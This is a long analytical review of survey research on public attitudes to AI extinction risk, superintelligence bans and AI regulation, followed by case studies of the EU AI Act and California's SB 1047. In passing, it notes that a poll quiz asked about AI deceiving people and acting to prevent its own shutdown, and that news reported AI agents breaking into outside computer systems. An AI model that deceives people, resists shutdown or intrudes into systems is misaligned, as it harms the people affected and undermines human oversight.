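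The experiments can't show the effects of years of coverage, because participants read five headlines only once. The participants had probably seen warnings about extinction before, since the experiments began eight months after the 2023 statement. They also rated each risk separately, so they could be worried about all of them at once, whereas newspapers have to choose what to put on the front page and regulators have to choose which problems to assign staff to. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. The experiments don't rule this out.

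That version of the hypothesis needs its own evidence. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks one form of it into two steps, first that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, and second that these distract from present harms. The paper questions both steps. For example, ChatGPT may instead have caused the investment, which may then have led to more warnings.

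### Which warnings make people act

People may worry about a catastrophe without doing anything about it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children ranked highest, and messages about extinction ranked last, behind those about weapons of mass destruction, inequality and mental health.

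Trippenbach and colleagues give three reasons why warning of extinction might be a poor way to mobilise people. People avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and pay less attention to dangers unlike anything they have experienced. The researchers tested none of these explanations. They also only compared the messages with one another, so even the most effective ones may not have persuaded anyone to sign anything. In their focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely saw protecting them as a political matter.

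Three short messages may not represent a theme well. Trippenbach and three co-authors all work for advocacy or communications organisations or think tanks, but they want governments to reduce the risk of extinction, so they had no obvious reason to prefer this result.

### Prompted and unprompted answers

Survey estimates of how many people expect AI to threaten humanity vary widely, largely because only some surveys mention AI in the question. Since December 2022 the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise awareness of such risks, has asked people to list three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years. It counts anyone who mentions AI, robots or computers as aware of the risk. About 7 percent of Americans mentioned one of these in an early survey. A later survey found 24 percent, and the group's most recent figure is 34 percent.

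Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, put a similar open question to 1,452 British adults in the summer of 2024. Only 9 percent mentioned AI, compared with 58 percent for climate change, 42 percent for nuclear and similar weapons and 25 percent for asteroids and other cosmic events. In 2023, 17 percent of Britons chose AI from a list of causes in a poll by the company YouGov, although YouGov's respondents picked fewer causes on average. Rethink Priorities suggests that some people find extinction from AI plausible only once somebody mentions it, or worry that they would look silly if they raised it themselves.

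Questions that name AI get higher figures, though the figures also depend on what people are asked to agree to. The table compares three American polls by Quinnipiac University Poll (*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), YouGov (2025) and the magazine The Argument (results presented in Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026).

| Poll | Date | Statement about AI | Result |
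|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | September 2026 | Future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 73% concerned |
| YouGov | 2025 | AI could cause the end of the human race | 37% concerned in March, 43% later |
| The Argument | May–June 2026 | Humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% thought it likely |

Wording can't explain all of these differences. Quinnipiac conducted its poll after a series of news stories about AI agents breaking into outside computer systems, while YouGov's poll came before them. But a person only has to think something might happen to be concerned that it could *potentially* threaten survival. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52 percent were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33 percent about AI agents doing harm on their own.

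The rise in unprompted answers may be the most interesting trend here, because no pollster suggested AI to these respondents. But the trend is uncertain. The survey that found 24 percent had only 300 participants, so the true figure could easily be five points higher or lower. The participants also came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and its users may hear more about AI than most Americans do.

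### An evening at Harvard

A longer argument may persuade people more than five headlines. In March 2026, about 180 people at Harvard University heard a short talk by Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. Before and after the event, the audience estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe, assuming nobody did much to restrain AI companies.

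*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the mean estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent among the 89 people who answered both times. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 didn't change it. The median rose from 50 to 70 percent, which overstates the change. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60 percent and 60–80 percent, so the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of another.

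People who had heard only a little about the subject changed their minds most. Nine of the 15 raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

These were people who had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title. Before Soares spoke, 93 percent already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 poll, 70 percent of American voters agreed with the same sentence, as did about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Someone who finds the whole idea ridiculous would probably have stayed at home, so the study can't show how that person would respond. It also had no comparison group and no later survey to check whether the change lasted, and some people may have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted. (The speaker was also one of the two researchers.)

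### The statement on superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter rules on AI, published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, which it defined as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists signatories including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. According to AI Safety Newsletter, Dean Ball objected that the statement didn't explain how a prohibition would work, while Scott Alexander defended such statements as a way to motivate people to work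 out the details.

Because the statement made public support a condition for lifting the prohibition, the institute also released a poll. The public affairs firm Bryson Gillette had surveyed 2,000 American adults a few weeks earlier. Sixty-four percent thought that "superhuman AI" should never be developed, or not until it was safe and controllable. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that 30 percent chose "never", so roughly 34 percent would accept superhuman AI once it was shown to be safe.

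Respondents first read a description of superhuman AI. It included the ability to "outmaneuver human organizations" and to design better AI systems, and mentioned both "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks". Most respondents had probably never thought about the subject and needed some description, but their answers are partly a reaction to this one. Sixty-seven percent thought that solving major scientific problems was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 66 percent thought that possible human extinction was a good reason not to, so at least 33 percent must have accepted both reasons.

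The institute's president, Max Tegmark, told the press that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure counts everyone except the 5 percent who wanted development as quickly as possible, so it includes people who were content to leave superhuman AI to normal business processes and people who had no clear view.

### Polls in 2026

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a federal regulator had written safety rules. Common Dreams reported that in a Data for Progress poll, 68 percent of likely voters supported the bill and 25 percent opposed it. Support was 72 percent among Democrats and 63 percent among Republicans. Since the bill combines a ban with a pause, the poll doesn't measure support for the ban alone.

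Bryson Gillette asked a simpler question later that month. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58 percent of 1,000 registered voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, and 61 percent thought humans would keep little or no control over it. The firm's 2025 poll asked a different question of a different population, so the two results don't show that opposition fell.

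Other polls that month found less support for stopping AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow its development but not stop it. When Quinnipiac offered four options for "powerful AI systems", 47 percent chose to slow development and 30 percent chose to stop it until someone could evaluate the systems' safety. A person can want to slow AI in general and ban superintelligence, so these polls don't directly contradict the others. But people who mainly want caution may also support a ban if their only other option is to oppose it.

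### Ahead of policymakers, or a weak attitude?

These polls may show that the public wants action on catastrophic risk sooner than its representatives do. When the statement came out, Axios' *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence* (2025) reported that people who warn of AI doom had lost influence with American policymakers. Almost a year later, Sanders became the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). By then, several polls had found majority support for keeping superintelligence on hold, including majorities in both parties where pollsters reported results by party.

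The people who hold this view don't seem especially ignorant, either. In Bryson Gillette's 2025 poll, 72 percent of those who scored highest on a quiz about what AI can already do wanted to hold back superhuman AI, compared with 49 percent of the lowest scorers. But respondents earned points for knowing that AI can deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown, so the quiz partly measured how much they had heard about the dangers.

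The other reading is that agreeing with a frightening statement is easy and reflects a weak attitude that has little effect on what people do. Jain's figures are the best evidence for this. Of the 27 percent of voters who thought extinction from AI was likely, most (25 percent of all voters) left AI out of their two most important issues, so only about 2 percent of voters both expected extinction and gave AI high priority. Trippenbach and colleagues found that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low despite the 2023 statement. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when the press reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after talking to chatbots.

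People who give the risk of extinction a low priority may still sincerely believe in it. Someone can believe that nuclear war is likely and still vote based on the price of food, especially if no candidate offers a way to prevent the war. Before September 2026, few American voters could have chosen a candidate because of a plan to ban superintelligence.

The evidence so far better fits a weak attitude than a strong one. People lean towards caution when a pollster raises the subject, but most don't raise it themselves, and the size of the majority depends on which answers the poll offers. Weakly held opinions can shift sharply once a campaign begins, as support for GM food labels did in California in 2012. Pollsters could test this by giving people the best arguments against a ban, including the medical advances it might delay, and then asking whether they still want one.

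## What people ask for when they say AI needs regulation

About two-thirds of Americans tell pollsters they want more regulation of AI. That figure includes both people who want a law against faked videos and people who want all AI research to stop. People agree much less about who should write the rules, and pollsters seldom ask them what they would give up to have those rules.

### American opinion in 2026

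In late September 2026, the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research interviewed 2,140 adults from its randomly recruited panel. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, roughly a quarter thought the pace was about right, and 8 percent thought it was too slow.

In October, *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the progressive polling project Navigator Research, found that 66 percent of respondents wanted more regulation, up from 60 percent in December 2025. Only 12 percent wanted less. Majorities of frequent users (62 percent) and of people who said they love the technology (57 percent) also wanted more regulation.

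The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March. According to ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse*, about two-thirds thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. So did 43 percent of the people who expected AI to have a very positive effect on the country.

| View | Poll | All | Democrats | Republicans |
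|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too quickly | AP-NORC, September 2026 | 64% | 76% | 54% |
| AI needs more regulation | Navigator Research, October 2026 | 66% | 74% | 61% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg, February–March 2026 | About two-thirds | 77% | 53% |

Majorities in both parties gave the cautious answer each time, but the share was 13 to 24 points higher among Democrats. ScienceBlog overstates the similarity when it describes the support as coming from each party "in roughly equal measure".

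The three questions also measure different things. Someone can think AI is moving too fast without wanting a law, and a person who asks for "more" regulation may know little about how much there is already. The two autumn polls, like Quinnipiac's September poll, came after the news about AI agents' break-ins, which may explain part of the rise since December.

In another September poll, half of 1,502 registered voters thought AI was moving too fast, 14 points less than in the AP-NORC poll (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*). The sponsor was a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a politician whom the AI industry had opposed in his failed run for Congress. It would presumably have welcomed a higher number, so the difference more likely comes from the wording or from polling registered voters rather than all adults.

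### Perceived risk

People who see AI as dangerous are much more likely to want it slowed down or partly banned. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analysed a survey of 1,099 American adults from the summer of 2023. They measured perceived risk by how strongly people agreed, on a scale from 1 to 7, that AI was likely to cause human extinction and that it might harm them personally, other Americans and future generations. Three more statements measured support for slowing AI down, and another three measured support for banning AI smarter than humans, data centres large enough to train it, and sentient AI.

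The researchers then used regression to compare people with similar backgrounds, exposure to AI and levels of trust. Among them, people who perceived one standard deviation more risk scored about three-quarters of a point higher on the seven-point scale in support for slowing AI (0.49 standard deviations) and about one point higher in support for bans (0.59 standard deviations). Background characteristics and exposure explained only 6 to 8 percent of the variation in support. Adding trust raised this to between 20 and 28 percent, and adding perceived risk raised it to 46 percent.

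These relationships may look stronger than they are. People answered everything in one sitting and mostly on the same scale, so someone who tends to agree with statements would appear both worried and in favour of bans. The survey also can't show whether worry leads people to support bans or supporters of bans adopt the worries that go with them.

A larger survey found a much weaker link between perceived risk and wanting regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. They asked whether AI was an opportunity or a risk, and how far people agreed that it "requires regulation". Average agreement was 5.28 out of 7, ranging from 4.77 in India to 5.59 in China. The correlation between seeing AI as a risk and wanting it regulated was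 0.11. In the American survey, perceived risk correlated at 0.60 with support for slowing AI and at 0.64 with support for bans.

After adjusting for country, background and other attitudes, people who saw AI mainly as a risk scored 0.63 points higher on wanting regulation than people who saw it mainly as an opportunity. Those who thought it was neither scored 0.21 points lower than the opportunity group.

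The most likely explanation is that the two surveys' questions covered different policies. Few people who are hopeful about AI want it banned, but many want it regulated, so a question about bans separates the worried from the hopeful much better than a question about regulation does. Concern therefore seems to lead fairly directly to a demand for slowing or stopping AI, but it poorly predicts who wants AI regulated in general.

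### Benefits, values and politics

Europeans who saw no benefit in GM food mostly rejected it. Americans who see little benefit in AI are also less willing to see it used, but they are about as likely as others to want it regulated. O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2023), in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, surveyed 3,524 American adults in 2021. They also surveyed 425 master's students who had just taken a course in AI, most of whom had technical jobs.

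For the public, the researchers fitted a structural equation model, which estimates a set of linked regressions together. In their model, people's backgrounds and values (individualism, egalitarianism, dislike of risk and scepticism about technology) could affect their views on regulation directly, or indirectly by changing how much benefit they saw in AI. The full model explained 20 percent of the variation in support for government regulation. It explained only 8 percent when the researchers removed the paths leading from values, but still explained 19 percent when they instead removed the paths from perceived benefit to support.

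The model assumes that values shape opinions about AI rather than the reverse. That is reasonable, since few people would have rethought their politics because of AI in 2021, but the data cannot confirm it.

Older and more conservative people in this survey saw less benefit in AI and were less willing to see it used, yet they were less willing to have the government regulate it. People with high incomes and city dwellers tended to favor both AI and regulation more. The words "by the government" in the question may have lowered support among conservatives. In the 2023 survey, which asked about bans instead, conservatives were slightly more supportive than liberals, although only a government could enforce a ban. Lundgren and Tallberg, whose question did not mention a government, found no link between left-right ideology and support for regulation.

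In Germany, so many people supported legal requirements for AI that there was little disagreement to explain. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) uses telephone interviews with 1,506 people aged 14 and over, which a polling company conducted for the German government in June 2023. The researchers built a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect questions whose answers help to predict one another, and each question has a table of probabilities for its answers.

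In the network, the probability of wanting legal requirements was 90 percent overall. It was 94 percent for left-wing voters, 88 percent for right-wing voters, and 73 percent for people who thought the EU's planned AI law was too strict. The fear that AI would become uncontrollable made almost no difference to this probability, but it did affect how strict people wanted the rules to be. Among those who felt this fear strongly, 48 percent thought the EU law was not strict enough, compared with 17 percent of those who strongly rejected the idea.

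Cremaschi and colleagues report that people's views of the EU law explain 32.9 percent of the variation in support for legal requirements. Their tables imply a much smaller share. By the formula they give, it is the variance of the predicted support across the four possible views of the law, divided by the variance of the answers themselves:

0.0040 ÷ 0.0897 ≈ 0.045

That is less than 5 percent. The probabilities are a better guide here than the published shares.

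### Low trust in companies and governments

Many people who want AI regulated doubt that anyone will do it well. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, an overview of surveys from several countries, reports general support for regulation but low to middling trust in technology companies and governments. Americans gave Pew similar answers in 2024. In the AP-NORC poll, 31 percent approved of how President Trump was handling AI. Asked which party would handle it better, 23 percent chose the Democrats, 21 percent chose the Republicans and 39 percent trusted neither.

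People can want rules from a government they distrust without contradicting themselves. They may think a mediocre regulator is better than none, or doubt the government's motives but not its power. In the 2023 survey, Americans rated their trust in governments at 3.09 out of 7, slightly below their trust in AI companies (3.42). But their average agreement that governments have the power to enforce AI rules effectively was 4.79.

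Bullock and colleagues conclude that people who trust the government more support restrictions on AI more strongly. In their full model, each additional standard deviation of trust in government was associated with 0.16 standard deviations more support for slowing AI and 0.12 more for bans. Trust in AI companies was associated with less support for slowing AI (−0.14) but had no detectable association with support for bans. Trust in AI itself was associated with less support for both.

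In the simple correlations, however, people who said they trusted governments more were *less* likely to support slowing AI (−0.28) or banning it (−0.20). They usually trusted AI companies too (the two kinds of trust had a correlation of 0.68) and tended to trust AI itself. Trust in government predicts support for restrictions only when one compares people with the same levels of trust in AI companies and in AI itself. In practice, people who trust the government often trust most institutions and see no great need to slow AI down.

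The survey of seven countries found no clear link between trust in government and wanting regulation, so it gives no reason to expect demand for rules to rise or fall with that trust.

### Which regulator people prefer

Navigator Research asked Americans to pick the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI. Forty-eight percent chose independent experts from outside both government and the AI industry, and 33 percent chose a new federal agency similar to the Food and Drug Administration. AI companies and an international organisation, such as one run by the United Nations, each got 21 percent, and 17 percent trusted nobody on the list.

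Fewer than half of people put even the most popular answer in their top three. Independent experts can't fine a company or take a product off the market unless a law gives them the power, and how independent they are will depend partly on who appoints them. An agency like the Food and Drug Administration employs scientists and consults outside experts, so the two most popular answers may describe much the same arrangement, though only one mentions the government.

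When people have to choose who should write AI rules, they only slightly prefer governments to technology companies. Lundgren and Tallberg tested this with a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between two proposals whose features vary at random. Each person saw nine pairs, three each about AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Each proposal aimed either to protect people's safety or to promote innovation. Either governments or technology companies would write it, and it would apply either nationally or internationally.

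Across all seven countries, proposals from governments were 2.9 percentage points more likely to win than proposals from firms, at 51.4 and 48.6 percent. These figures include pairs in which both proposals had the same kind of author, which happened about 43 percent of the time. In those pairs each proposal wins half the time on average, whoever wrote it. Removing them gives the share of direct contests that governments won:

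(0.514 − 0.43 × 0.50) ÷ 0.57 ≈ 0.525

Governments therefore beat firms only about 52 or 53 percent of the time. The proposal that happened to be first on the page won 56 percent of the time, so its position mattered more than who would write the rules. (The random order keeps this from distorting the other results.)

The preference for government was strongest in China, at 10.5 points, compared with 2.8 points in the United States. Brazilians slightly preferred firms. Across the seven countries, people had no detectable preference about who should write rules for the workplace, but they favoured governments for policing and warfare. Even people who highly trusted technology companies slightly preferred governments to write the rules.

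Americans also disagree about which level of government should act. In the Annenberg survey, 52 percent wanted the federal government to take the lead instead of the states.

### How far to believe the polls

Some people agree with almost any statement a pollster reads out. Bullock and colleagues included a way to check for this, since the same people rated both "I support" and "I oppose" government regulation that slows AI. On a seven-point scale, someone who answers consistently and gives the first statement a 5 should give the second a 3, so the two ratings add up to 8. The averages were 4.90 and 3.40, which add up to 8.30. Subtracting the "oppose" rating from 8 and averaging it with the other removes the tendency to agree:

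(4.90 + 8 − 3.40) ÷ 2 = 4.75

Agreement bias therefore added only about 0.15 points, and the corrected average is still above the midpoint of 4. *Public opinion on AI safety*, a summary of the same survey project, reports that 71 percent supported regulation that slows AI. That figure is probably a little too high, because it includes people who would agree with either version of the statement. The survey had no reversed statements about bans, so the same correction isn't possible for those results. Questions that offer a choice between more and less regulation largely avoid agreement bias.

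Polls that never mention a trade-off are harder to defend. The conjoint experiment made people choose between safety and innovation, and they preferred safety. By the same calculation as above, they chose it in about 61 percent of direct comparisons across the seven countries and about 65 percent in the United States. In China and India the preference was too small to distinguish from chance. A 2025 Gallup survey also included a trade-off, and 80 percent of Americans preferred to keep rules on safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. Gallup's partner on the survey was the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants America to stay ahead in AI.

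But people who already think AI is moving too fast lose little by accepting slower development. None of these surveys asked people to accept a specific loss such as higher prices, later medical treatments or a Chinese lead, which would be a harder test. The answer may also depend on who is asked. Politicians are most likely to meet people with high incomes, high education and professional or managerial jobs, and this group preferred safety by 8.5 points less than people with none of these.

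Many respondents also know little about the laws they are judging. In the German network, the probability of having heard of the EU's AI law was 23 percent, yet only 8 percent had no opinion on whether it was too strict. (Interviewers may have described it first.) The evidence suggests that ignorance isn't behind the demand for rules, because people who know more don't want fewer of them. Lundgren and Tallberg asked three factual questions, such as which of four companies develops AI. The 23 percent who got all three right were slightly more supportive of regulation, by 0.26 points out of 7. The American master's students also supported government regulation as much as the public did, though they were far keener on AI.

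People can recognise the name of an AI company without knowing how a licensing system would work. In the 2021 survey, the public's views on regulation were much the same for medical AI, driverless cars, weapons and three other uses, while the students' answers varied more. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found that students were much more likely than the public to want government regulation of autonomous weapons and of software that predicts crime. Most of the public seems to have one general attitude to regulating AI rather than a separate view on each use.

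Vague wording is the most serious problem. Whether the question said "AI" or "robots" made no detectable difference in Zhang and Dafoe's split-sample experiment, but the choice of verb seems to matter. When O'Shaughnessy and colleagues asked the same people both questions, more of them agreed that AI should be "carefully managed" than that it should be "regulated by the government". In the Bores poll, voters in both parties agreed that the American public should decide the future of AI, not billionaires in Silicon Valley. Few people would choose the billionaires, so this answer is weak evidence of support for any particular law.

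People also mildly approve of very different proposals under the name of regulation. In the seven-country experiment, they chose between proposals and rated each one from 1 to 7. The least popular combination was national rules written by technology firms to promote innovation, which many campaigners would not count as regulation. Its predicted rating was still 4.46, above the midpoint of 4. The most popular combination, international rules written by governments to protect people's safety, scored only 4.81.

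### Where the parties agree and disagree

People agree most on what the government should aim for. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll said that keeping AI under human control and protecting American workers should be extremely or very important priorities for the government. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers on these goals and on promoting innovation, but differed more over limiting environmental harm and competing with other countries. Respondents did not have to rank the goals, so the same person could ask for both strict human control and faster innovation.

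About three-quarters of respondents in Quinnipiac's September poll wanted to slow or pause the development of powerful AI systems.

Public opinion on bans is less settled. In the 2023 survey, average support for the three bans ranged from 4.64 to 4.82 out of 7, not far below support for slowing AI, but answers varied widely. People in that survey leaned towards a global ban on sentient AI. A year later, however, Dreksler and colleagues asked about AI with "subjective experience", and more people opposed a ban than supported one.

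People have firmer opinions about local data centres than about AI regulation in general. In the Annenberg survey, nearly half of respondents opposed new AI data centres in their area and 21 percent were in favour. Strong opponents made up 31 percent of all respondents. Unlike "AI regulation", a data centre is something people can picture. They might have to live with its noise and its effect on their electricity bills, and a council can vote on whether to allow it.

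Human control has much more support, but it could mean that a doctor has to approve an AI's diagnosis, that a data centre needs an off switch, or that nobody may build AI smarter than people. These would need different laws and would be unpopular with different industries. A legislator who wanted to act on the views of the eight in ten people who support human control would have to guess which kind they meant.

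## Three decisions on AI law, 2023 to 2025

Between 2023 and 2025, politicians in Europe, California and Washington decided on specific AI laws. The European Union added rules for the most capable AI models to a law it was already writing. California's governor vetoed a bill on such models, then signed a weaker one a year later. The US Senate refused to stop states from making their own AI laws. Throughout this period, most Europeans and Americans told pollsters they wanted AI regulated, so general support can't explain why the results differed.

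### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its draft regulated AI by use, so software that screens job applicants would face strict requirements and a spam filter would face almost none. A general-purpose model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, can do both tasks and many others, so it had no obvious place in the draft.

Some experts saw a gap in the EU's draft AI law long before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, which Deccan Herald's *How nations are losing a global race to tackle AI's harms* says "blindsided" European policymakers. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who advised the Commission, sent 20 pages of comments on the draft and warned that its list of high-risk uses left out most AI systems. The Future of Life Institute, which later organised the statement on superintelligence, raised the same problem in August 2021. *ChatGPT Didn't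 Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026) adds that the Slovenian and French governments took it up when they chaired the Council, where national governments negotiate. Uuk works for the institute and has some reason to stress its foresight, but the dates support the account. The Council agreed its version of the law on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT came out. That version already covered general-purpose AI, though it left the hardest details for the Commission to settle later.

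ChatGPT had more effect on the European Parliament. Dragoș Tudorache, who led the law through Parliament with Brando Benifei, said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Europe’s first AI rules* that any doubt about whether to cover general-purpose models "quickly vanished". In April 2023 the two of them and ten colleagues promised rules for these models, also called foundation models. They gave their reasons in *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (2023). AI was improving faster than they had expected, the public now had access to it, and hundreds of academics and executives had signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in development. The members mentioned no polls.

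The public wanted government action on AI, but not necessarily Parliament's rules on foundation models. In IE University's *Survey reveals that 68% of Europeans want government restrictions on AI* (2023), 68 percent supported restrictions to protect jobs, up from 58 percent a year earlier. Parliament's rules were about safety, rights and copyright, and would have saved few jobs. Most Germans had probably not heard of the AI Act, judging by their government's telephone survey that June.

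Public worry may have affected legislators indirectly. Gabriele Mazzini, who led the Commission's drafting of the AI Act, told a Swiss newspaper in 2025 that "apocalyptic scenarios" and a lack of time had produced a bad law. European elections were due in 2024, and he recalled that everyone wanted to be able to tell citizens, "We are regulating this for you". Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, which quotes the interview, is hostile to the law, and Mazzini now has doubts about regulating AI at all. Still, his account fits Kingdon's idea of the national mood, since politicians were acting on their own sense of what voters wanted.

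EU lawmakers and officials heard much more from companies than from voters. *Byte by byte* (2023), by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 277 meetings about AI that members of Parliament had reported that year by mid-October. Of these, 185 were with companies or trade associations, as were 84 of the 97 meetings counted for senior Commission officials. A count of meetings can't show that anyone changed their mind, but Parliament's lead negotiators had proposed in March to treat systems like ChatGPT as high-risk, and by June Parliament had settled on lighter duties.

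In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models, partly to protect their own start-ups, such as France's Mistral. A YouGov poll then found that more than two-thirds of people in each of those countries, and in Spain, wanted developers to prove that such models were safe. The three governments were therefore going against what most of their own voters told pollsters. Control AI, which was campaigning for the rules, published *Polling Shows Europeans Want Legal Requirements for AI Development* (2023) days before the final talks.

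The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December, after a session that lasted 36 hours according to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024). Developers of general-purpose models must document them, follow EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training material, with some exemptions for free and open-source models. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous behaviour, secure them against attack and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The people in the YouGov poll had wanted developers to prove that a model is safe before releasing it, but the law does not require this.

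Experts and officials therefore put general-purpose models on the agenda, and ChatGPT made the issue urgent. Given public opinion, legislators had little reason to fear voters if they acted, but the rules themselves did not come from public opinion.

### California's SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. According to California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the final version initially applied to a new model if

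training computation > 10²⁶ operations *and* training cost > $100 million

It also covered some expensive modifications of these models. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety plan and make sure it could shut the model down. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. The state attorney general could have sued developers who broke the rules, and a new Board of Frontier Models would have approved updates to the thresholds.

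Some of the best-known AI researchers publicly disagreed about the bill. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, opposed it, as did Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Andrew Ng, a founder of Google Brain. Li argued in *Fortune* that developers would stop sharing their models, fearing they would be held responsible for what others did with them, and that this would hurt universities and small companies. Ng thought legislators should regulate what people do with AI rather than the technology itself. Supporters replied that the bill covered only the most expensive models and that the leading companies had already promised to do much of what it required.

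These researchers disagreed partly about how likely a catastrophe was. But Li's objection could be right even if advanced AI is very dangerous, because a law can do harm without reducing the danger.

### Rival polls

The bill's supporters and opponents each produced polls that favoured their side. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that wants strict rules, ran several. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, promoted Rosenblatt's (2024) *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*. The American Prospect compared most of these polls and found another, from the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which co-sponsored the bill.

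| Poll in 2024 | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, May | 77% | not reported |
| AIPI, July | 59% | 20% |
| AIPI, early August | 65% | 25% |
| Rosenblatt, 9–12 August | 28% | 46% |
| AIPI, late August | 70% | not reported |
| AIPI with Dean Ball, 13–14 September | 62% | 25% |

The Chamber's poll produced a different result from the others, probably because of its wording. Respondents first read that AI could bring up to 11 million new jobs to California. They then read that SB 1047 could make "small startup companies" pay tens of millions of dollars in fines and might drive businesses out of the state. They read no argument for the bill. The description was also misleading, since few small start-ups could spend $100 million on training a model.

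AIPI's questions were fairer but focused on safety tests and catastrophic harm. The last poll is probably the best, because AIPI wrote it with Dean Ball, a policy researcher who was sceptical of the bill. The full question, given in AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, described the new board and the possible lawsuits, and included the opponents' argument that the bill would harm open-source AI and concentrate power in a few companies. A clear majority of the 1,018 likely voters still supported the bill.

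That majority wasn't very firm. When the same poll named prominent people and groups on both sides, 48 percent agreed more with the supporters and 33 percent with the opponents. The list of supporters included Hinton and Bengio, but the opponents were mostly politicians, investors and unnamed academic groups. The poll therefore didn't test what voters would have thought if they had known that leading AI researchers disagreed.

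Answers about who should regulate AI also depended on how the question was framed. In the Chamber's poll, 51 percent preferred federal policies and 25 percent preferred state ones. When AIPI's poll raised the possibility that Congress would do nothing, 47 percent wanted California to take the lead and 34 percent wanted to leave it to the federal government.

The polls suggest that most Californians would have accepted the bill once someone explained it. They don't show that many would have thought less of the governor for vetoing it. AIPI acknowledged that AI mattered less to voters than other issues.

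### The veto

The legislature passed SB 1047 by large majorities, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". He objected mainly that the bill selected models by size and cost. He argued that smaller models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and said that any California law had to rest on "empirical evidence and science".

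Newsom's complaint about high-risk settings resembles the approach in the European Commission's first draft, which regulated AI by use. By then the EU had decided this was not enough and adopted a threshold based on computing power. It is also strange to leave the largest models unregulated because some small ones may be dangerous too. He could have signed the bill and asked for another on smaller models.

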